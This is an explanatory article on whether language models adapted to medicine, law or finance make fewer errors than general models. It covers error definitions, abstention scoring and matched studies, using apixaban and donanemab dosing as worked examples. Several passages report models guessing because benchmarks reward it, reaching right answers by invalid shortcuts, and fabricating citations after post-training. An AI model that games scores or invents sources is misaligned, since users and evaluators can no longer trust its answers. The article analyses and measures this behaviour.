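# Do language models grounded in domain data make fewer errors than general models prompted zero-shot?

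## What is compared with what

A language model grounded in domain data is a general model that a developer has adapted to one field, such as medicine, law or finance. The developer either trains the model further on material from that field or connects it to a search program that retrieves documents from the field for each question. A simpler option is to put the question directly to a general model, one sold or released for any use. This is called zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains only an instruction or a question, with no solved examples. Developers of adapted models typically claim that the domain data improve the answers, as Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) observe of medicine in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Studies that test such claims often use the same terms for quite different comparisons, so their results can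 be interpreted only once it is clear what each adaptation changes.

One example is a question about the dose of apixaban (Eliquis), a blood thinner. According to the US FDA's April 2025 label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, most adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation (a heart-rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke) should take 5 mg twice daily. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: they are 80 or over, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.5 mg/dL or more. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL meets the first two criteria, so the correct answer is 2.5 mg twice daily.

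### How a general model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They gather a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model estimates which token comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers the model uses to compute its predictions. Developers then usually train the model on instructions paired with good responses and on ratings of its output, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.

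A model's weights have limited capacity and are not a copy of the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. At 3.6 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold roughly 3 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion could hold roughly 30. This is a rough extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Still, it gives a reason to expect a large general model to hold more medical facts than a small one before either is adapted.

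A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original source, such as the opening of the encyclopedia article where it appears. They count it as known only if the model answers correctly across every phrasing they try, including questions asked in the reverse direction. For apixaban, a model might complete the label's sentence about the reduced dose but give the wrong figure when a user describes a patient in everyday language. In both situations the model is working closed-book, which means it answers from its weights alone, without documents or search.

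Prompting does not change the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is the source of the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, as many as the prompt could hold. For the dosage task, a few-shot prompt might list ten patients with the correct dose for each and then describe an eleventh.

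Brown and colleagues say the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard" because an instruction alone may not make clear what form the answer should take. A user who wants the dose and frequency of apixaban may get two paragraphs on blood thinners. A few examples in the prompt would have shown the model the right format without giving it any new information about the drug.

"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt. A general model prompted zero-shot may have processed thousands of dosage questions during training, and it may have web search switched on. An adapted model can also be prompted zero-shot, and in many tests it is. The relevant comparison is therefore between models with and without the added domain data, and a study has to show that the prompts do not account for the difference.

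### Three ways to add domain data

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of training on text from one field. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan et al., 2026) describes its goal as getting the model to internalize specialized medical information. A developer might collect the labels of all drugs on the US market and train the model to predict them token by token. Each time the apixaban label comes up, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to predict the doses printed there. The training data at this stage is running text, without questions or example answers.

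Fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. One input might be the 82-year-old's age, weight and creatinine, with "2.5 mg twice daily" as the output. Brown and colleagues put the usual number of pairs at thousands to hundreds of thousands. The pairs show what the task requires, in this case a single dose that follows from the criteria on the label. They can also supply facts, but only those they happen to include. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes a common version called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, leaving a hundred to a thousand times fewer numbers to adjust.

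*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) uses "unsupervised fine-tuning" for what most other papers call continued pretraining. A "fine-tuned" model may therefore have been trained on either plain text or solved examples, and readers need to know which to interpret its error rate, since the two may not have the same effect.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies domain data when a question is asked, without changing the model's weights. A search program finds passages in a document store that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. For the 82-year-old, the search should return the part of the apixaban label on adult dosing, and the model then has to apply the rule to the patient. If the FDA revises the label, the developer only has to replace the document.

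Ovadia and colleagues compare the options to students taking an exam on an unfamiliar topic. A model with retrieval is like a student who has the textbook only during the exam, a model with further training is like one who studied it beforehand, and an unadapted model is like one who lost access to it when the teacher announced the exam. Developers can also combine the methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model and then giving it documents to consult.

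In everyday technical use, "grounding" mainly means retrieval. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* documentation defines it as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information", through web search or a customer's own data. Ren and colleagues use the word more widely and call continued pretraining a foundational step for grounding models in the medical domain. "Domain grounding" can cover both senses, but the distinction matters to users because a retrieved passage can be attached to the answer. A pharmacist could then check a dose against the retrieved drug label, which wouldn't be possible if the model had only learned the label's contents in training and there was no particular document to attach.

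### Three comparisons under one wording

"The medical model made fewer errors than the general model" can report the outcome of at least three different experiments.

In a matched comparison, researchers test one base model with and without the grounding and hold everything else fixed. Ovadia and colleagues write this as M′ = F(M, B), where a method F uses a knowledge base B to turn a model M into a new model M′. The method succeeds if M′ answers a larger share of the test questions correctly than M did. Jeong and colleagues apply the same logic to continued pretraining, comparing pairs of models that have the same architecture and size and differ only in the additional medical training. This is the design that lets researchers attribute a change in errors to the domain data, but the result applies only to the base model tested. A gain for a weak base model may shrink or vanish with a stronger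 one, and a matched comparison alone does not show whether the adapted model beats the best general model a hospital could buy.

Other studies set a small adapted model against a much larger general one. That is a reasonable test for an organisation with a practical choice to make. Jeong and colleagues mention the cost of commercial models and the privacy of patient data as reasons to want an open model of one's own, and such a buyer needs to know how much accuracy the choice costs or gains. The result mixes two quantities. If *e* stands for the share of questions a model gets wrong, then

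*e*(adapted) − *e*(general) = [*e*(adapted) − *e*(base)] + [*e*(base) − *e*(general)].

Only the first bracket measures the effect of the grounding. The second is the difference between the two models before any adaptation, which depends on their size, age and the rest of their training. Suppose the base model gets 40% of the questions wrong, the adapted version 30% and the large general model 20%. The grounding removed a quarter of the base model's errors, but the adapted model's error rate is still ten points higher than the general model's. Conversely, if a recent base model gets 28% of the questions wrong, its adapted version 30% and an older general model 35%, the adapted model makes fewer errors than the general model even though the adaptation made it slightly worse.

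Comparisons between a commercial specialist product and a general chatbot leave even more differences uncontrolled. A legal research service or a clinical reference tool may differ from the chatbot in its underlying model, document collection, search program, hidden instructions and date of last update, and the vendor need not disclose any of these. The chatbot may search the web, in which case both products use retrieval. A product can also give fewer wrong answers by declining more questions rather than by answering more of them correctly. Such a study can show which product did better on a given set of questions at a given time, which may be enough for a law firm choosing between them, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from the domain data.

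The latter two designs compare systems that differ in several ways, including grounding. A matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the domain data, although its two versions may respond best to different prompts.

### Why domain data should reduce errors

The argument for expecting fewer errors from grounded models is that specialist questions need specialist knowledge, and grounding supplies it. This argument depends on five premises, and each can be false even if the others are true.

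1. The general model's errors come from missing domain knowledge or from unfamiliarity with the conventions of the task. Consider a patient of 79 who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1. A model might quote all three criteria for apixaban correctly, treat 79 as if it met the age limit, and recommend the reduced dose. Only one criterion applies, so the dose should be 5 mg. More label text would not address this error, because the model already had the rule. Ovadia and colleagues list such reasoning failures separately from a lack of domain knowledge among the causes of factual errors.

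2. The data contain what is missing. Donanemab, which Eli Lilly sells as Kisunla, is an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease. On an earlier FDA label the first three infusions were 700 mg each, followed by 1,400 mg every four weeks. The current label, Lilly's *KISUNLA*, with dosing changes dated July 2025, starts at 350 mg and rises through 700 and 1,050 mg to 1,400 mg. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, notes that the total amount over the first infusions is the same, but the pace is not. A document store from early 2025 would supply the old schedule, and a system that reproduced it faithfully would recommend twice the current starting dose.

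3. The method gets the information into the answer. The apixaban label also covers blood clots in the legs and lungs, for which the dose is 10 mg twice daily in the first seven days. If the search returns that passage for a patient with atrial fibrillation, the model receives an accurate sentence about the wrong condition. Guruprakash and Krithika warn that in such a case the model "will faithfully quote the wrong passage". Training has a counterpart to this problem: a fact that appears only once or twice in a large corpus may leave no usable trace in the weights.

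4. Nothing else is lost on the way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on dosage questions about adults with atrial fibrillation, where every correct answer is either 2.5 or 5 mg. A user then asks about a child of 20 kg who needs apixaban for a blood clot. The label's weight table gives 6 mg twice daily for the first week and 3 mg twice daily after that. The original model might have replied that children's doses depend on weight, whereas the fine-tuned one returns 5 mg. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through further training catastrophic forgetting.

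5. The general model does not already have the information. The FDA approved apixaban in 2012 and publishes the label openly. Jeong and colleagues point out that general models may have trained on relevant medical text already, possibly on the very text that developers later use for adaptation. A small base model could then improve after training on drug labels, while a large general model gave the right dose all along. A matched comparison on the small model would find fewer errors, and a comparison with the large one would find no advantage. This premise is much safer for a hospital's unpublished protocol, or for a rule that changed last month, than for a standard dose of a common drug.

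Each premise may hold only partly, and the shortfalls add up. Suppose a base model makes 100 errors on a test, 40 of them because it lacks knowledge of the domain or its conventions. The documents cover 30 of those 40, and retrieval corrects 24. If the added text also misleads the model on 10 questions it previously got right, 86 errors remain. Grounding has reduced the model's errors, but a larger general model that makes 80 errors on the same test without documents is still more accurate.

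## What counts as an error

Studies of grounded models differ in what they count as an error, so a comparison of 86 errors with 80 means little until the researchers say what they counted. Many count only wrong answers. Some count claims that the retrieved documents do not support. Studies also differ on whether a refusal to answer is a failure or a success.

### Kinds of error

A wrong answer conflicts with the correct answer. The 82-year-old patient in the apixaban example should take 2.5 mg twice daily, so "5 mg twice daily" is wrong. A grader needs only an answer key to detect this error.

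"Hallucination" is harder to define. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Adam Kalai, define it as false information that a language model outputs, which would include the wrong dose. *Innovation* (2026) sets out a theoretical framework that defines hallucination without reference to truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as an answer to a question on which the model should have abstained, so a wrong dose in reply to an answerable question would not count. A broader working definition covers any statement presented as fact that is false or that its cited source does not support. It suits comparisons between grounded and general models,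 provided that a study reports falsehood and lack of support separately.

A claim is ungrounded if the documents that the model received or cites do not support it, even if the claim is true. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care and treated grounding as separate from factual correctness. It did not count a study as checking grounding if the study only compared answers with a reference answer. By that standard, 41 studies checked grounding, and 22 checked it at the level of individual claims, citations or sentences. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether the documents supported the answers.

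An omission leaves out something the user needs, even though every statement in the answer is true. For example, a user might ask who should take the reduced dose of apixaban, and a model might reply that it is for patients aged 80 or over who weigh 60 kg or less. That is correct, but it leaves out that high creatinine is a third criterion and that any two of the three are enough.

How harmful a recommendation is depends on what happens if someone follows it. A wrong approval year for apixaban and a doubled dose for a frail patient each count as one wrong answer, but only the doubled dose could cause a serious bleed. Zhao and colleagues found that 45 of the 157 studies formally measured safety. They did not count accuracy or agreement with clinical guidelines as a measure of safety.

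An abstention is a refusal or a reply that gives no definite answer. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes between questions that nobody could answer as posed and questions that have an answer the model lacks. If the 82-year-old weighed 70 kg and the user had not mentioned creatinine, the label would not be enough to determine the dose, and asking for the creatinine value would be the right response. When the prompt includes age, weight and creatinine, the same reply fails the user, though less badly than a wrong dose would.

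### Cases that divide the definitions

Suppose a model gives the right dose for the 82-year-old but cites the label's passage on blood clots in the legs. A grader who only compared the dose with an answer key would mark this correct, but one who also checked the citation would mark it as an error. A pharmacist who checked the citation would find a dose of 10 mg and have to look for the right dose again.

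A faithful summary of an outdated source has the opposite problem. An answer that accurately cites the starting dose on the old donanemab label is fully grounded but wrong, and possibly dangerous. A study that measured only groundedness would count it as a success. The classification in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) has no category for this error because it leaves out faults in the document collection.

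Multiple-choice tests can hide errors of reasoning. A model might choose 2.5 mg for an 82-year-old patient because the patient is over 80 and has a creatinine of 1.1, which the model wrongly treats as above the limit. The answer is correct only because the patient's age and weight together qualify them for that dose. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong dose for a patient of the same age and creatinine who weighed 70 kg.

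There is some evidence on how often models reach a correct answer by an invalid shortcut, such as working through the options, but it comes from mathematics and science problems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarizes this work by Ren et al. (2026), which is separate from the medical survey by Ren and Fan. The rate was 2.2% on the easiest problems and 37.4% on the hardest. These figures are probably too low, because the detector missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed.

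### One test, three error rates

Abstention complicates comparisons the most, because it changes the denominator of the error rate as well as the number of errors. Suppose two systems take the same 200-question test. System A answers every question, 150 correctly and 50 incorrectly. System B answers 120, 105 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines the other 80.

| Measure | System A | System B |
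|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question asked | 25% | 7.5% |
| Wrong answers per question answered | 25% | 12.5% |
| Questions without a right answer | 25% | 47.5% |

Either system's vendor could truthfully claim the lower error rate. To choose between them, a buyer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If one wrong answer cancels out *L* right ones and an abstention counts as zero, A scores 150 − 50*L* and B scores 105 − 15*L*. A scores higher only if *L* is below 45/35, or about 1.29.

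For a student revising for an exam, *L* may well be under 1. For a hospital pharmacist it could be 10, which gives A a score of −350 and B a score of −45. Both would do worse than a system that declined every question, unless somebody checked the answers. The formula also doesn't penalize abstentions, even though the pharmacist still has to look up the dose.

Now suppose that A is a base model and B is the same model with retrieved documents and an instruction to answer only from them. The grounding removed 35 wrong answers and 45 right ones. It reduced the rate of wrong answers by 70% but nearly doubled the share of questions left without a right answer. The instruction to decline, rather than the documents, may have caused most of the change, and the researchers would need to give A the same instruction to find out.

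*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a trade of this kind. During training, a model received a reward of one for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for an incorrect answer. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell slightly.

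### Scoring a refusal

Some tests of short factual questions, such as the 4,326-question SimpleQA, avoid the problem by reporting separately how many responses were correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reader can work out all three rates above from these figures, but not from accuracy alone.

The best-known argument for scoring in this way comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Part of it concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which generates text is implicitly also judging which statements are valid, and that its errors in generating are tied to its errors in judging:

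err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or invalid. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is small and barely weakens the bound. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, it implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A dosing rule found only in one hospital's protocol is more like a birthday that appears once than the standard dose of a common drug is.

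The other part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. On a four-option question, a random guess is worth 0.25 points, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes. Developers use such scores to choose between models, and the argument is that this selects for guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

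Two OpenAI models from 2025 were also tested on SimpleQA, once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

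When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. The original gap reflected how often each model answered, but an accuracy table would have made it look like a gap in knowledge.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of *L* points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. The same formula explains why systems A and B tie at an *L* of 1.29. The threshold there is about 56%, and A's 80 additional answers added 45 right and 35 wrong, so about 56% of them were right.

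Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method helped all four frontier models tested at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state such a rule.

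In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this explanation. They argue that language models hallucinate because their architecture continues patterns in text and has no means of detecting when a continuation lacks a basis in fact. They think better scoring can change how often a model outputs "I don't know", but the model still has no way to determine when that answer is warranted. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces an abstention if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, though such a checker can only confirm facts in its database.

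The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this objection, because GPT-5-mini's abstentions, though far from perfect, were not random. When told to guess, the model attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had earlier declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

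Evidence that incentives cause the guessing is more mixed. *KARL* (2026) varied the reward during training and found that rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy and eliminated abstention, while a fixed penalty for wrong answers could make the model abstain too much. Naboulsi tested released models and found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. However, the increase was not concentrated on the questions where the incentive account predicted it, and the models may have been following the instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven". Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the practical objection that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but make the product worse to use.

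Whichever side is right about the cause, the scoring problem still affects comparisons of grounded and general models. A retrieval system that declines to answer when its documents lack the information will lose accuracy points to a model that guesses.

### Which stage failed

Developers can't tell what to repair from an error rate alone, even a carefully defined one. Leung and colleagues built a retrieval system of the kind that companies use and sorted its errors into 16 types across four stages: splitting documents into passages, retrieving passages, reranking them with a separate model, and generating the answer.

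Errors can arise when the system splits documents, ranks passages, or writes the answer. In one example, the split cut off the sentence saying that a company had introduced an online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. In another, the system retrieved a passage stating the sentence a defendant received but ranked it too low to reach the model that wrote the answer. Failures in writing the answer include inventing a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient whose records mention none, and answering a question about fundraising that the documents do not cover.

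The system made 832 errors on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine (27%). Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier attributed 239 of them to splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. More domain documents would not obviously have reduced any of these types of error, since the benchmark's documents already contained the answers to the answerable questions. A better general model might have reduced the generation errors.

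The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Total errors fell to 534, or 17%. Errors from the first three stages fell by more than half, but generation errors rose slightly to 288, and answers with fabricated content increased from 34 to 53. Whether these changes improved the system therefore depends on whether all errors are counted or only fabrication.

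Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the classifier attributes an error to generation whenever the model had enough information to answer. A question answered wrongly both times could therefore move from "retrieval" to "generation" once the right passage was retrieved. The classifier is also unreliable. It matched human annotators on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the specific type in only 40.3%. The fall in total errors is much better supported than the shift between types.

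### Errors in long answers

The simplest automatic score is exact match, which gives credit only if the response is identical to the reference answer. It works for a multiple-choice letter or a date, but it marks almost all long answers wrong, including correct ones that are worded differently from the reference.

Word-overlap scores are more forgiving, but they don't measure whether an answer is correct. BLEU mainly counts how many of the answer's words and short phrases appear in a reference text, and ROUGE mainly counts how much of the reference appears in the answer. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* warns that neither captures factual consistency. If the reference is "The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily", the wrong answer "The dose is 5 mg twice daily" shares six of its seven words and would score 86% on a simple measure of overlap. The correct answer "The patient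 should take a 2.5 mg tablet every morning and evening" would score about 32%.

The distortion grows with length, because one wrong number in a 300-word answer barely changes the score, however dangerous it is. An omitted condition is just as easy to miss if it is only a few words long. Overlap can also favour the fine-tuned model in a comparison. A model fine-tuned on answers in the style of the reference will tend to reproduce its wording, so it can score higher than a general model prompted zero-shot, which has had no examples of that style, without getting any more of the facts right.

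## Further training on domain text

Developers can keep training a model on text from a field so that it can answer questions about that field from its weights, without a document store. Whether this lowers the error rate depends heavily on the text the model was already trained on and what the developers do with it after this further training.

### From a corpus to an adapted model

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, built a German medical corpus for continued pretraining from a web crawl. They had a general model label about 260,000 documents as medical or not, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, and ran it on 428 million German documents. The classifier kept 7.3 million documents, which held about 2% of the words in the crawl. Measured against the general model's labels, 95% of the documents it kept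 were medical, and it missed a fifth of the medical documents. Such a classifier selects documents by topic, not accuracy, and the crawl includes forum posts and blogs, so a model trained on the corpus may learn to predict bad medical advice along with good.

The next step repeats the original pretraining on the new text. The training algorithm lowers the average next-token loss,

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all tokens before it),

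where *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose a model reaches the point in the apixaban label where the reduced dose appears and gives "2.5" a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, it adds only 0.51. The formula weights all tokens equally, and the dose is one token among perhaps twenty in its sentence. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by learning how drug labels are worded, before it has learned many doses.

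If the corpus is purely medical, the loss does not penalize the model for getting worse at anything else. This is how forgetting happens: the algorithm changes weights that also served other tasks. A common precaution is to mix in general text, known as replay, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

(1 − α) · loss on domain text + α · loss on general text.

A larger α protects more of the earlier abilities but leaves less of the training for the domain. A follow-up study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026), cites two examples. Colombo and colleagues mixed a small proportion of general data into the corpus for a legal model, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that replay preserved earlier abilities.

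Continued pretraining is particularly likely to damage a model's ability to follow instructions, because training on articles rewards the model for continuing articles. Some developers do the instruction tuning after the continued pretraining. Others start from a model that already follows instructions and repair the damage later, and researchers disagree about which order is better. Doll and colleagues tried to repair it by merging, which means interpolating between the weights of the adapted model and the original. In their first study, this only partly restored instruction-following, and the adapted models became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. In the follow-up, they tested the merged models on general benchmarks and found no catastrophic forgetting.

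### Why more reading might not help

The main argument for continued pretraining is that it can teach a model rare facts. A pretrained model tends to get facts wrong if it saw them only once, as Kalai and colleagues showed with their birthday example, but a medical corpus might contain the same fact fifty times. Such a corpus also exposes the model to abbreviations and phrasing that are uncommon elsewhere.

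The general model's training data may already include the domain text. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, was the main source of new text for nearly all the medical models that Jeong and colleagues examined. Common open datasets for training general models often include PubMed too. Training on the same papers again may improve recall of some of their content, but it adds no information.

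### Early gains, and a financial model

The first well-known results came from much smaller models. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, a model with about 125 million parameters, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews, then fine-tuned it on eight classification tasks from these fields. The extra pretraining raised scores on most of the tasks and helped more in the two scientific fields, whose text was least like RoBERTa's original training data. Jeong and colleagues list similar findings from the same period for legal judgments, German novels and patient reports. In nearly all this work, researchers fine-tuned the models on the task before testing them, so the results did not show that training on domain text improves a model's zero-shot answers.

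In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks, with a wide lead on questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of companies and people.

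The comparison showed buyers that a general model could beat an expensive specialised model released in the same month. Because the two systems differed in size and training, it could not show what the financial text had contributed. Many people still took it as evidence that specialised models were not worth building.

### Medical models against their own base models

The best evidence on the effect of the text itself comes from matched comparisons in medicine. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were made from, using exam questions. The longer version of the study covers ten pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and adds questions about real clinical notes, such as what an abbreviation stood for or whether the patient had diabetes. The exam questions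 came from 13 multiple-choice sets.

For each model and test, the researchers tried 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of three solved examples, and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. In the zero-shot runs, they varied only the format. They counted a reply as correct only if it clearly matched the right option, so rambling or ambiguous replies were errors.

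To decide which model did better, the researchers redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. If the middle 95% of these differences included zero, they counted the result as a tie. This step matters because many of the tests are small. The anatomy set has only 135 questions, so a lead of two or three questions is weak evidence that one model is better.

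The table gives the shares of comparisons that the medical model won, tied and lost. "Forced choice" means that the model could output only an option letter.

| Questions and prompt | Free reply: win / tie / loss | Forced choice: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, three examples | 12.1 / 49.8 / 38.2% | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7% | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3% |
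| Exam, zero-shot | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8% | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0% | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0% |

The first free-reply figures are averages over the seven models. The longer paper pools all the comparisons instead and gets 12.4%, 49.4% and 38.2%.

When models could reply freely and the prompt included three solved examples, the medical models lost about three times as often as they won on exam questions and twice as often on clinical notes. The ratio for clinical notes is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 30 comparisons on three of the eight note datasets. The notes in the other five were too long to leave room in the prompt for solved examples.

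With forced choice, where the models could output only a letter, the losses on exam questions fell from more than a third to about 15%, and in the zero-shot runs wins slightly outnumbered losses on both kinds of question. Many of the original losses were therefore probably failures to answer in the required form. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, an extreme case, lost to its base model on every note dataset in the zero-shot setting but won on half of them with forced choice. An unusable reply is still an error in a product, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost medical knowledge.

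"Medical adaptation" here also covers more than continued pretraining. In the zero-shot setting, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B never lost to their base model on the clinical notes, and they won on 87.5% and 75% of the datasets, respectively. Their training data included conversations and exam questions, while their shared base model, Llama-2-70B, had received no instruction tuning. Jeong and colleagues warn that these gains may therefore be overestimates, because the base model could not reliably produce a suitable answer without examples. The four models trained only on papers and clinical guidelines provide the cleanest test of training on running text. On the exam questions with three examples, they had 6 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses. BioMistral-7B had all six wins, but its absolute accuracy was fairly low.

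### How earlier papers found improvements

The developers of these medical models had mostly reported gains, and Jeong and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. They reviewed nine model families, two of which also process images. Three of the nine had never been compared with their base models, and some of the other comparisons used unequal conditions. For instance, the developers of Meditron-70B fine-tuned it on a set of exam questions and compared it with Clinical-Camel-70B prompted zero-shot on the same set. None of the nine papers tested for statistical significance.

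Jeong and colleagues then reproduced the optimistic result with their own data. They chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any difference in raw accuracy as a win. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Prompt choice alone could reverse a result, even with significance testing. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B went from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses. On one test, the formats that suited the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

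When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for a test, the medical models won 53.8% of the exam comparisons and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. As in the 2020 results, continued pretraining can improve a model's performance after fine-tuning even when it does little for the model's answers beforehand.

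All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests covered only questions with fixed answer options. The study does not rule out gains on longer answers, or gains from training on text the base model had never seen.

### Gains in German

Doll and colleagues found clearer gains than Jeong and colleagues did. They trained three general models on their German corpus and tested them on German medical exam questions, with one solved example in the prompt. The table shows the average share of wrong answers.

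| Base model | Before | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.3% | 43.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 35.1% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 28.1% | 26.5% | 25.1% |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. The two smaller models improved by around six points, which is unlikely to be chance. The 24-billion-parameter model improved by only 1.6 points after training and 3 points in total after merging, so chance could explain either gain. After adaptation, the better of the two smaller models still made more errors than the unadapted larger model.

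The pattern would make sense if stronger models have less left to learn from the corpus. But three models are too few to establish it, and there is evidence against it. Doll and colleagues describe a study in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The specialised models did better at every size, and their advantage for a given amount of computing grew with size, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less. They measured how much probability a model gave to the correct options, not how many questions it got right.

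The German gains may arise partly because general models were trained on little German medical text. However, Qwen's developers have not disclosed their training data, and the German corpus came from the public web, so the base models may well have been trained on many of the same pages. If so, concentrated repetition helped even without new information, at least for the smaller models.

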